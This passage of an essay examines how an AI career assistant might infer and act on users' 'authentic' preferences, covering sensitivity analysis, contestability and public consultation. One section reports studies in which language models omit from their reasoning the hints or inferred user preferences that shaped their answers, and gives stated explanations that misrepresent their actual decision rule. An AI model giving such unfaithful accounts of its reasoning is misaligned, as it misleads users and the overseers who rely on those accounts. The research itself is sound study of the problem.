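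Hitchcock and Knobe attribute these results to how people imagine alternatives. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something normal in its place and ask whether the outcome would have been different. People's sense of what is normal combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. Hitchcock and Knobe think imagining alternatives this way is useful, because the abnormal factor is often the best one to change.

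The word "caused" could mislead the career assistant's designers. Suppose Lena would have sought promotion if either her employer had promoted people from her town or her mother had been less cautious. Tom considers the employer's policy normal for the area and says her mother's caution caused Lena's reluctance. Priya considers the policy wrong and says the employer caused it. They agree that either change would have led Lena to seek promotion. If the assistant had a rule to remove "whatever caused the reluctance", the rule would conceal a value judgment. The designers can avoid this by listing what would happen if each factor changed.

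Some philosophers infer from such experiments that causation itself depends on norms. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, replies that this doesn't follow, even if our concept of causation is normative. On McDonald's view, one thing causes another only relative to a set of alternative possibilities. The professor caused the shortage relative to the possibility that he left his pen and the assistant still took hers, and the assistant caused it relative to the possibility that she left hers and he still took his. Norms lead us to focus on the professor, but both causal relations hold regardless of what we think about who may take pens.

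McDonald also argues from psychology that even very young children notice causes without needing norms, using cues such as one object touching another just before it moves. This argument is less conclusive, since McDonald allows that norms might affect which cues children notice. But Priya and Tom's case doesn't depend on this argument, because even Hitchcock and Knobe accept that the underlying structure, which records what depends on what, treats every factor equally. Two people can agree on that structure and still disagree about what to call the cause.

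### Is every technical choice a value choice?

The Stanford course uses the example of an AI assistant that helps 5,000 reviewers assess 10,000 conference papers. The assistant learns from past reviews, so its designers have to decide which reviewers to learn from, what to assume about their preferences, how to weight them and when to override them. The course presents all of these as value choices, which designers can make consciously or unconsciously but can't avoid.

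This is right about the weights. Suppose 100 senior reviewers write 10 reviews each and 400 junior reviewers write 2 each. The senior reviewers have 56% of the influence if every review counts equally, but 20% if every reviewer does. Priya and Tom could know exactly how both schemes would affect the assistant and still disagree about which one is fair.

It is less convincing about how designers interpret behaviour. In one of the course's examples, a reviewer writes 800 words per review and another writes 400, so the designers collect more data from the first. But the first is a professor who teaches little, and the second is a postdoc who works 60 hours a week and writes reviews at midnight. Designers who want to learn from experts should stop relying on length once they learn that it mostly reflects spare time. They can do this without changing their values, because length was a bad measure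 of expertise.

The course also criticises models that ignore a reviewer's workload, since busy reviewers become less tolerant of marginal papers. It suggests a correction:

score = fit between reviewer and paper − λ × number of papers assigned

With λ = 0.1, a reviewer who has eight papers scores each 0.8 lower than the fit alone would imply. The size of λ is a factual question. If Priya and Tom both want to predict reviews, they have nothing left to argue about once they know λ, except perhaps whether the extra accuracy justifies collecting the data. But knowing λ doesn't settle whether a paper should be penalized because its reviewer was tired.

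A choice can have unfair effects without resting on a judgment about fairness. A bug that deleted every review written after midnight would hurt postdocs, but nobody would defend it. Someone could still defend the course by pointing out that factual mistakes treat people unfairly too. Junior reviewers who get poor help from the assistant will use it less, so it will have less data about them and help them even less. This is a good reason to check technical choices carefully. But calling every mistake a value choice could make mistakes harder to correct, because designers who are wrong about review length could reply that their critics just have different values.

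### If there are facts about authentic preferences

A realist about value may object that calling an assumption normative makes it sound like a matter of opinion. Perhaps there are facts about which preferences are authentic, just as there are facts about which mushrooms are poisonous. The assumption that Lena's attachment to her town is her own would then be a hypothesis about her rather than a view the designers impose on her.

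The test identifies assumptions that causal evidence can't settle, but those assumptions may still be true or false. Alexandrova also leaves open whether value claims state facts, and offers her rules for mixed claims to people on both sides. If realists are right, the designers have more reason to be careful, because they could be wrong about authenticity even if everyone agreed with them.

But the realist has to explain how designers could test the hypothesis. If designers predict that 45% of Lena's group will seek promotion after three years of real openings, they can count how many do. Observation may not show whether her attachment to her town is authentic, however, since she could behave exactly the same way if it weren't. The realist can point to arguments about particular cases, such as Enoch's objections to rival tests of autonomy. These arguments expose bad definitions but haven't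 produced agreement, so designers who choose Enoch's test over Khader's are relying on a disputed hypothesis when they advise other people about their careers.

Acting on a hypothesis about someone without their permission can be an imposition even if the hypothesis is true. A doctor who makes the correct diagnosis still needs the patient's consent to operate, and designers who are right about Lena still need her consent to act on what they've inferred.

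### Letting people's higher-order preferences decide

The designers could try to avoid judging authenticity by leaving it to each user. They would ask Lena whether she wants to be someone who wants promotion, and count only the preferences she endorses. This respects her more than a test chosen by strangers. It also works well when a person's preferences conflict, since the man who regrets his furious replies could tell the platform to ignore them.

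However, higher-order preferences have causes too. If Lena grew up hearing that ambitious people are selfish, she may not want promotion and may also be glad that she doesn't. Asking her whether she approves of being glad wouldn't settle the matter, because her upbringing could have shaped that answer as well. The young woman in Enoch's example endorses her preference to go hungry for her husband, so a system that trusted her endorsement would help her do it.

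A defender of the proposal could reply that Lena should decide which of her preferences count because it is her life, even if outside influences shaped her higher-order preferences. This seems to be the best argument for the proposal, but it is about who has the right to decide. Priya and Tom could know everything that shaped Lena's view of herself and still disagree about whether her view should be final. The proposal therefore rests on a normative assumption, though many people would accept it.

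### Whether admitting values makes the result arbitrary

Even if value judgments affect the answer, Alexandrova's account of mixed claims suggests that designers can't get any answer they like. Facts can support value judgments without proving them, much as observations support a scientific theory without proving it. She gives the example of developmental psychologists, who came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions does to orphans. If Priya and Tom learned everything about how promotion affects people like Lena, they might disagree less about values.

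Alexandrova worries more about two other dangers. One is imposition, when researchers use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. She recalls a Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An engineer who thinks that predicting clicks is what learning preferences means would make the same mistake.

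She proposes three rules. Researchers should state the value judgments in their methods and acknowledge the alternatives. They should check whether their result holds under the different values people might bring to it. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a discussion that includes experts, the people who will use the results and a representative sample of those affected.

Designers can avoid a lot of argument by checking whether their choice of baseline changes what the assistant shows. Suppose it shows management jobs to any group in which at least 40% of people would want promotion. In Lena's group, 45% would seek promotion after three years of real openings, 46% would after a childhood with wide opportunities and unchanged ties, and 64% would if that childhood had also loosened the ties. All three figures pass, so designers who disagree about these baselines can still agree to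 show the jobs. If the threshold is 50%, only the 64% figure passes, and they have to choose a baseline. The group's present preferences, at 26%, fall below both thresholds, so a designer who relies on them would disagree with all three designers at 40% but only with the one who uses the 64% figure at 50%.

Research on well-being has similar cases. Alexandrova says that good measures of child well-being are meant to be valid under all the main theories of well-being, because they track conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people. Whether economic growth makes people better off, however, depends on the measure, because Kahneman and Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

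For such cases, Alexandrova points to a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures of national well-being gave a complete picture and balanced subjective and objective indicators properly. The final measure included both subjective indicators, such as life satisfaction, and objective ones, such as life expectancy. She doesn't claim it was perfect, and she admits that the fuller discussions she proposes would be expensive and might achieve little.

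Peters doubts that mixed claims need new rules, because he thinks conditionals already help with both inattention and imposition. They do help with inattention, since a researcher who writes "if well-being is life satisfaction" has stated the definition openly. They protect less against imposition once a company acts on the result, because Lena never sees the condition and so gains little from it.

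Alexandrova's third rule is harder to apply to a career assistant than to national statistics. The Office for National Statistics needed one measure for the whole country, so it made sense to look for one that most people could accept. The assistant has to advise Lena in particular. If a representative panel from her town discussed the baselines and chose the 64% figure, the designers would have a better reason to use it for the group, though Lena could still say the panel was wrong about her.

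## How a system could state its assumptions and what depends on them

Alexandrova's first two rules were to state the value judgments in a method and to check whether the result holds under other values. The career assistant's designers could follow both by completing a fixed procedure before the assistant acts on any preference it has inferred:

1. State the estimand in ordinary words.
2. List the assumptions that lead from the data to the result.
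3. Mark each assumption as testable, as factual but untestable with the data at hand, or as normative.
4. Recompute the result under the main alternatives.
5. Report the range of results, and which assumptions account for most of it.
6. Let the assistant act without asking only where the alternatives recommend the same action.

Sociologists, epidemiologists and psychologists already have tools for most of these steps, but they made them for research papers. A paper's readers can suspend judgment, but the assistant has to list some job first.

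### Stating the estimand

In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask social scientists to state their target quantity precisely, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. The statement should define a quantity for each person and name the population to average it over. They argue that this makes it clearer how evidence bears on a theoretical question.

"How much Lena's group values promotion" doesn't meet this standard, because it leaves out the comparison. A better statement is "the share of the 500 people with restricted opportunities who would be seeking promotion today if they had grown up with wide opportunities and kept their present community ties". This makes it obvious that the figure depends on a childhood none of them had, which is easy to miss in a database column labelled "promotion preference". Tom can now object that such a childhood is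 irrelevant. For categories such as Maria's faith, the designers would also have to write down how they define the category, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* recommends.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The estimate for this quantity is 46%. It depends on an assumption that the table can't confirm, that people with the same ties but different opportunities are otherwise alike. That assumption could be false if, for example, ambitious parents move to places with more jobs and also raise children who want promotion.

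Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong such an assumption would have to be to change the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a simple version called the E-value. As VanderWeele explains, it is the smallest association with both the treatment and the outcome that would let an unmeasured confounder account for the whole observed effect. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

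E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The risk ratio is the outcome's frequency in one group divided by its frequency in the other. CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions* describes a study in which infants fed only formula died of respiratory infections 3.9 times as often as breastfed infants. The researchers hadn't recorded whether the parents smoked. The E-value is 7.3, so smoking could explain the whole difference only if it were very strongly associated with both formula feeding and infant deaths. At the lower end of the confidence interval, where the risk ratio is 1.8, the E-value is 3.0.

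For Lena's group, the ratio is 46/26, or about 1.77, and the E-value is 2.9. Ambitious parents could explain the whole gap if they were 2.9 times as common among people with wide opportunities and their children were 2.9 times as likely to seek promotion. But if the assistant gives management jobs a prominent place whenever at least 40% of a group would want promotion, the designers need to know what could bring 46% down to 40%, not whether the effect is zero. The same formula applied to 46/40 gives 1.6, so a much weaker hidden cause could change what the assistant does.

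In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur recommend naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with associations that researchers have already measured. The designers could look up how strongly parents' ambition predicts their children's. But no E-value would help Priya and Tom decide whether what Lena would have wanted after a different childhood is a good guide to what she wants now.

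### Running every defensible analysis

In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) propose a multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every reasonable way of preparing the data. They demonstrate it on two studies by Durante and others, who had reported that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depends on whether the women are single or in a relationship. The original researchers had to make five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Combining the reasonable options and dropping inconsistent combinations gave 120 versions of the data for the first study and 210 for the second.

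Durante and her colleagues found a statistically significant effect in both studies. In the multiverse, only 7 of the 120 versions of the first study produced a significant effect, as did 88 of the 210 versions of the second. Steegen and colleagues conclude that the first finding is too fragile to take seriously. They also found that the ambiguous answer about dating caused much of the variation in the second study, and point out that a clearer question would have cut the number of versions to 40 for the first study and 70 for the second.

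Priya and Tom could do the same with the career data. Suppose they aren't sure whether "seeking promotion" should mean having applied in the past six months or the past year, or whether close ties require weekly or monthly contact. They also disagree about the comparison. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Comparison | Results under the different definitions |
|---|---|
| Present preferences | 26%, 30% |
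| Wide opportunities, ties unchanged | 43%, 46%, 47%, 50% |
| Wide opportunities, ties loosened | 64%, 68% |

Better definitions would narrow the range within each row, much as a clearer question about dating would have done, but they wouldn't tell the designers which row to use. A multiverse analysis can therefore show a normative disagreement alongside factual and technical ones, and how much depends on each. Priya and Tom need to label the rows, though, because their disagreement would look like measurement error in an unlabelled list of eight figures from 26% to 68%.

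Committing to one analysis in advance would stop the designers from picking a baseline because they like the result, but it would still give the result of only one combination of choices, as Steegen and colleagues say of preregistered studies. They also admit that someone has to judge which options are reasonable. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short and colleagues (2026) write that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

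### Why averaging doesn't remove the disagreement

The three comparisons could be combined into one number. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging p-values as a first step towards summarising a multiverse, and consider it fair where all the choices seem plausible. Designers could likewise give 26%, 46% and 64% each a probability of being the right figure and take the weighted average, but the result would depend on those probabilities. With equal probabilities the average is 45%, which passes the 40% threshold. If Priya puts a probability of 60% on present preferences and 20% on each of the others, it falls to about 38%, and management jobs lose their prominent place.

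The designers could run the trial to test probabilities about a fact, such as how many people would apply after three years of real openings. They have no such test for the probability that Lena's attachment to her town is her own, so they would have to use moral arguments to defend choosing 60% over 20%.

Designers who agree on the probabilities still don't have to average. They could follow the most probable view, or rule out anything that is seriously wrong according to at least one view. Averaging assumes that views should have influence in proportion to their probability, and that a percentage point matters equally on all of them. The result also depends on how the designers count the alternatives. If they treat the two imagined childhoods as versions of one view and give that view half the weight, the average falls from 45% to 40.5%.

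An average may still be the best available rule when the assistant must act and can't ask anyone. The designers would then have to list the weights, and the decision to average, among their normative assumptions. They should also avoid presenting the 45% as a prediction, because it doesn't describe what anyone would do under any condition. Its match with the share who would apply after three years of real openings is a coincidence.

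### A record for Lena's group

A short record could start with the estimand as stated above and the estimate of 46%, followed by the assumptions that matter most:

| Assumption | Kind | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people are enough for a useful estimate | Testable, by observing more people | Sampling error alone allows roughly 38% to 54% |
| People with the same ties are otherwise alike | Factual, untestable with these data | A hidden cause with risk ratios of 1.6 could lower 46% to 40% |
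| Community ties count as the person's own, whatever produced them | Normative | Otherwise 64%, if wide opportunities would have loosened the ties |
| A different childhood is a good guide to what people want now | Normative | Otherwise 26%, the present share |

The labels can be wrong. Someone who thinks ambition is obviously healthy may label the last assumption as factual, so a colleague who disagrees should check the labels.

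Next, the designers decide what the assistant may do based on the record. Suppose a new user from the group signs up. The assistant includes management jobs in the results if at least 20% of a group would want promotion, and puts them at the top if at least 40% would. All three comparisons pass the lower threshold, so the assistant can include the jobs without asking. Only some pass the higher one, so it has to ask before moving the jobs to the top. The thresholds are also value judgments, because they depend on how bad the designers think it is to bother people with unwanted jobs or to hide jobs they would have liked.

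This rule resembles unambiguous desirability in that any single alternative can block a decision, so it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of alternatives. If the designers left out present preferences, the remaining comparisons would agree and the assistant would put management jobs at the top without asking. If they added a far-fetched comparison on which only 5% want promotion, the assistant would have to ask about everything. The assistant also has to show something while it waits for an answer. If it leaves the order of jobs unchanged, people who never reply will get the advice that suits their present preferences.

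### Two messages to Lena

Lena has pressed "not interested" on every management job, so the comparisons give conflicting results about her and the assistant has to ask. The message "You really want a promotion" would present a guess about a group as a discovery about her. It would also leave her without a good way to object, because "really" implies that she may not know her own mind.

Another message might read: "You've told us you aren't interested in management jobs. We estimate that between a quarter and half of people in your position would be looking for promotion if they had grown up with more jobs to choose from and stayed just as close to their community. This matters only if you think that what you would have wanted after such a childhood is a guide to what you want now. Would you like to see management jobs, or should we hide them?"

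This message uses the range for people who have close ties and aren't seeking promotion, because the 46% includes people who are already seeking it. It states the comparison and the assumption, so Lena can reply that the estimate may be right but that she doesn't care. The wording could still put pressure on her, and some people will find any such message intrusive. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which studied how people react to what language models infer about them, participants were uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences and 15 accurate ones. One participant wanted to be able to tell the chatbot it was wrong. That would help with the inaccurate inferences but not with the accurate ones, where people didn't want the system to bring the matter up at all.

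Lena's agreement to see the jobs would only weakly confirm the estimate. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared people who spent five days using a model that remembered their earlier conversations to people who used an ordinary one. The first group may have become more willing to accept plausible suggestions. The difference was small (0.17 standard deviations), but an assistant that has followed someone's career for years might have more influence than one with five days of memory.

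### Systems that show people what they have inferred

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system on Instagram and Facebook that shows users their inferred interests in words, such as "Painting" or "Reality TV". Users can add or remove interests, and their edits override later inferences. Internally, the system links each inferred interest to the user's actions. Requiring at least three linked actions for each interest raised the share of inferred interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference profile that the system captured from 46.2% to 28.7%.

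When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% reflected passing interests. In both cases the anchor failed, because the system had taken viewing as evidence of interest. Users could correct these errors quickly because they could see the interests the system had inferred.

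The display reveals much less than a record of assumptions would. Users see a ranked selection of labels, and the system uses the supporting events mainly to filter interests and find content. A label like "Painting" also doesn't reveal what the system counts as wanting something. In the study, users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched interests they had declared and 9.90% of the others, but they skipped the matching ones slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. Designers would conclude that the declared interests improved the feed if they took likes as the sign of what users want, but could conclude the opposite if they relied on viewing time.

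*PILOT* (2025) comes closer to showing grounds. This tool for controlling social media feeds stores a user's preferences where she can inspect and revise them, along with where each one came from and how it affects her feed. With something like this, Lena could find out that a single click three years ago is still affecting her results.

Researchers have also tried showing people their inferred values. The study in *AI and My Values* (2026) had people chat for a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the values it inferred with their answers to a 57-item questionnaire. According to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), participants could explore a graph of the topics they had discussed, with links to excerpts from their chats. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. This shows that such displays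 can persuade people, which is risky if the inferences are wrong. The links let participants check what they had said, but not whether it was good evidence of what they value.

### Incomplete lists and unread ones

No list of assumptions can be complete. The four in the table contain others, such as what counts as a close tie, and the designers can list only what they have thought of. Even ten assumptions with three options each give 59,049 combinations, too many to inspect by hand.

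Most users wouldn't read a long list, and as *PILOT* notes, people may not look for controls they don't know exist. The message to Lena therefore mentions only the comparison and one assumption, and it can link to the rest of the record. A sensible rule would be to show her any assumption that would change what the assistant does if she rejected it. The message would omit sampling error, because nothing she could say would alter it. But a short message can mislead by omission, and a company that wants people to accept promotions has a reason to leave out the assumption they are most likely to dispute.

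### Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

Suppose the company skips the calculation and has a language model read Lena's history, recommend jobs and explain why. The explanation might look just like the record, with a comparison and a list of assumptions, but have little to do with how the model produced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the output.

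In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes, they check whether it mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. In 2025, Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was an answer suggested by someone else, the average was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and many users see only the answer. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the acknowledgment, though some answers may just be brief. The method of classification can also shift the rates by almost 13 points.

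Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied a case much closer to the career assistant. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as her politics, and then asked about a matter such as a vote on resettling refugees. Sometimes the models received a summary that stated the preference, and sometimes they had to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an inbox search.

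Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. Every model mentioned this less often when it had to infer the preference, and less often when the information came through a tool instead of the user's message. The size of the second drop ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. An assistant that infers Lena's wishes from her emails works under both of the less favourable conditions. The test shows only whether the reasoning mentions a decision to tailor the answer, not whether that reasoning produced the answer.

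Other evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models make decisions, for example about whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decisions on slightly different cases, with and without the explanation. The score is

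gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

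However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A user who had read only the first explanation would have wrongly believed that the model followed this principle.

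*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested how well models report weights similar to those in a record. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give particular weights to the features of options when choosing between them, then had the models report those weights. The reports correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5, and further training improved them. This is far better than guessing, but with that correlation Lena could easily read that her family ties counted heavily when they had barely counted. How much a model needs its reasoning may also matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, and that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

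It would be safer to have an ordinary program calculate the 46% from the table, generate the record from the program's actual settings, and use a language model only to put the result into readable sentences. The designers can then test the record by changing an assumption in it. If they stop counting community ties as people's own, the figure should change to 64% and management jobs should move up the list. If the list stays the same, something other than the stated assumption is determining it. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test on Instagram by switching off, for random groups of users, the parts of the system that act on newly declared interests. The share of those interests that received a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that declaring an interest affects what people see.

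## Who may challenge the assumptions and who answers for them

Switching off an assumption can show whether it determines what the assistant recommends, but it doesn't give users a way to get the assumption changed. People who receive the message about management jobs may object to it for different reasons, and the company needs a different response to each.

### Correcting, disputing and refusing

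Suppose Nadia gets the same message as Lena because the assistant has wrongly recorded her as having close ties to her community, though she moved away years ago and rarely goes back. Of the 100 people in the table with restricted opportunities and no close ties, 50 aren't seeking promotion. If the same 100 people had wide opportunities, 70 would seek it, including between 20 and 50 of the 50 current non-seekers (40% to 100%). Her message gave the range as a quarter to a half. The company has to show her what it has recorded, let her correct it and recalculate whatever depended on it.

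Lena accepts that the record is accurate, but argues that what she would have wanted after a different childhood is no guide to what she wants now. She can't make this objection on a form that offers only a box for "incorrect information". The company needs to have kept the assumption she disputes separate from the estimate, so that the assistant can advise her without it. It also needs a person to consider her argument, because if she is right, the assumption may be wrong for other users too.

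Ruth, another user, writes: "You may be right about my childhood and what it did to me. I still don't want an app correcting what I ask for." She is claiming what Enoch calls sovereignty, the right to have the last word about her own life. Her objection doesn't depend on the estimate being wrong, so more evidence for it wouldn't answer her. The assistant has to stop acting on the inference. It must not demand a reason, give her worse service or treat her refusal as a clue to what she wants.

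Ruth's request is easier to build for than Lena's because an override button is enough for Ruth, while Lena is contesting an initial assumption. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which presents the perspectives of designers and developers, suggests letting users override a system's recommendations, but warns that initial assumptions and design decisions may be difficult to revise if the people affected contest them.

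### When an objection counts as a symptom

The hardest case is when the system's model includes an assumption about people who object. Suppose the assistant infers that Lena's preference is distorted, and she says it isn't. The assistant's designers assumed that people with distorted preferences usually deny it, so her denial makes the assistant more confident that hers is distorted, and a second denial would make it more confident still.

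Bayes' rule shows when this reasoning is legitimate. Let D mean that her preference is distorted and O that she objects:

P(D | O) = P(O | D) · P(D) / [P(O | D) · P(D) + P(O | not D) · P(not D)]

Suppose the assistant starts at 40%, and its designers think that 90% of people with distorted preferences would object, compared with 60% of everyone else. Her objection then raises the probability to 50%. This is coherent so far. But the same figures imply that if she had accepted the suggestion, the probability should have fallen to about 14%. The two possible results have to average out to the starting point:

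P(D) = P(D | O) · P(O) + P(D | not O) · P(not O)

If a user's objection counts as evidence of distortion, her acceptance must count as evidence against it. A system breaks this rule if it also treats acceptance as confirmation, on the grounds that she has "recognised" her distortion. Nothing she could say would then count against the assumption. Critics of psychoanalysis have long made the same complaint about analysts who treat a patient's disagreement as resistance.

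Even with correct arithmetic, the designers need a source for the 90% and the 60%. To measure these rates, they would have to know whose preferences are distorted, and they would decide that with the test Lena disputes. It is at least as plausible that people with undistorted preferences object more often, since they have good reason to say that their preferences are their own. If 80% of people with distorted preferences would object and 95% of the others would, Lena's objection lowers the probability that her preferences are distorted from 40% to 36%.

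Some objections dispute what "distorted" should mean and aren't evidence about D. Lena might say that her attachment to her town is her own even if injustice helped to produce it. How she came to hold this view doesn't show whether it is right, and the designers' views about autonomy have causes too. If the designers dismiss her view because of its causes, they can no longer learn from her that their definition is wrong.

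### What the remedies cost under oppression

The designers could adopt a rule against using an assumption to discount objections to that same assumption. They could still discount Lena's reply on independent grounds, such as evidence that her manager was standing beside her when she typed it. The rule has to cover groups of assumptions as well as single ones. Suppose the designers assume that restricted opportunities distort ambition and that people from cautious families misjudge their own pasts. They could use the second assumption to dismiss Lena's objection to the first, and the first to dismiss her objection to the second. A rule that covered only single assumptions would allow this, and Lena couldn't challenge either one.

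This rule has a drawback when oppression really did form the preference. The young woman in Enoch's example, who goes hungry for her husband, might answer that a good wife eats last. Her answer repeats the custom that the designers suspect shaped her preference, and that custom may be why she gives it, but under the rule they can't dismiss her answer for that reason. They can still ask questions that don't depend on the disputed assumption, such as whether she is ill from hunger and whether anyone would punish her for eating.

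A stronger remedy is to make the person's veto final within her own affairs, whatever anyone thinks of her reasons. This could harm someone like Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years. If an assistant had inferred that she would be better off leaving, and she had vetoed the inference, it would have had to keep giving advice that assumed she would stay. The extent of the harm depends on what the veto covers. It could stop the assistant from acting on wishes she hasn't expressed, but still let it show every user the number of a women's shelter, which requires no inference about anyone. Even so, some women who were only shown a number would stay longer than they would have with an assistant that kept raising the subject.

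The phrase "her own affairs" is also open to dispute. If the hungry woman is breastfeeding, her diet affects her baby too. A husband who controls his wife's phone can enter the veto for her. And the veto does little to protect someone the assistant has already influenced. *Constructive Alignment* notes that a definition of alignment as satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from those that get compliance by shaping what people want.

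The company could instead send objections to an independent reviewer. Suppose 1,000 people object, and 300 of them have distorted preferences. A reviewer who judges 80% of each group correctly would recognise 240 of the 300, but would also wrongly overrule 140 of the other 700. If each person had a final veto instead, nobody would be wrongly overruled, but all 300 would get advice based on distorted preferences. Whether the reviewer does better than the veto depends on the consequences of being overruled, which are minor for a list of jobs and serious for a marriage. Nobody could measure the reviewer's accuracy, though, because that would require an agreed test of distortion.

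Review can also expose people to new dangers. In a small town, the reviewer may know the woman's husband. Even if the reviewer is a stranger, she loses some privacy by having to explain her marriage, whatever the reviewer decides. If the company tells reviewers to apply its own assumption, they will repeat the original problem.

For the career assistant, giving Lena a final veto seems right, because the worst likely result is that she misses some openings, and she can ask to see them again at any time. The rule against self-protecting assumptions is still needed for the estimates and defaults that affect people who never reply. Review makes most sense when there is evidence that somebody else is dictating the answers, since a veto would then protect that person instead of the user.

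### Who else may object

Lena's veto settles what the assistant does for her but leaves open the default for the other 499 people in the table who grew up with restricted opportunities, many of whom will never change a setting. They have a claim to be heard on an assumption about their shared history, and they know things about that history that the designers don't.

But they may not agree. If the company asked all 500 to vote on whether their present wants should guide the advice, the 370 who aren't seeking promotion might outvote the 130 who are. A designer who suspects adaptation could reply that the vote just counts the adapted preferences again, which is the self-sealing argument applied to a whole group. A panel of people who left the town and prospered would probably give too much weight to leaving. Vasanti can say with authority how her marriage seemed to her before and after she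 left it, but women who left can't speak for every woman who stayed.

The wider public has grounds to challenge the assumptions when the advice affects other people. If the assistant rarely shows management jobs to people from poor towns, fewer of them will become managers, and the next generation may conclude that such jobs aren't for them. That could justify a rule that every user must be able to see every opening, but it wouldn't entitle the public to decide what Lena wants.

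Consulting more people doesn't necessarily reveal an agreed standard. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people who seemed to share values such as truthfulness defined them in conflicting ways. People also disagreed openly about how human-like a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. A survey might find that nearly everyone wants an assistant to respect "authentic preferences", but the designers still wouldn't know whether Lena's attachment to her town counts as one.

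### Research on contestable AI

A small field of research on contestable AI studies how people can dispute automated decisions. Kars Alfrink and colleagues define contestable systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", and say that these systems also establish a procedure connecting the people subject to their decisions with the people who control the systems. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a speculative design study of public AI, describes a framework they built from a literature review. It consists of five system features and six development practices, each matched to the people involved and to a phase of the system's life. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework and that practitioners would need more guidance and examples to use it.

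Most people seem to think of contestability more narrowly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions from people and organisations on a discussion paper about Australia's AI ethics framework. Most submissions treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, like an appeal, rather than something designers could build into a system. They also called for notice of the decision, an explanation that could provide grounds for a challenge, and clarity about what people can contest in the first place.

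An appeal works reasonably well for someone turned down for a loan, because she knows it happened. If the career assistant moves management jobs to the second page, Lena may never notice there was a decision to appeal. Even a successful appeal might change only her own list. *Contestable Camera Cars* cites Marco Almada's view that people should also be able to intervene while a system is being built, when designers choose assumptions like the ones about Lena's childhood.

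An explanation alone doesn't give users this power. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) treats explanations as only one of the things a contestable system needs, and points out that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't include correcting the system when an explanation exposes a fault. A company could therefore tell Lena exactly why it hid the jobs and keep hiding them.

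*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) takes the idea furthest. It criticises approaches that let users supply data but give them little influence over how developers define or interpret values, and it proposes systems that help users express, negotiate and contest values as they arise. This comes close to what Lena needs. But if each user negotiates separately with the assistant, the company can satisfy the few who complain and keep the same default for everyone else. The negotiations therefore also need to reach someone who can change the default.

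### A thousand people rank OpenAI's answers

Some developers have asked the public about values before deciding how a model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to gather public preferences. The researchers turned these into a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, and trained a language model to follow it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise involving the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good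 answer.

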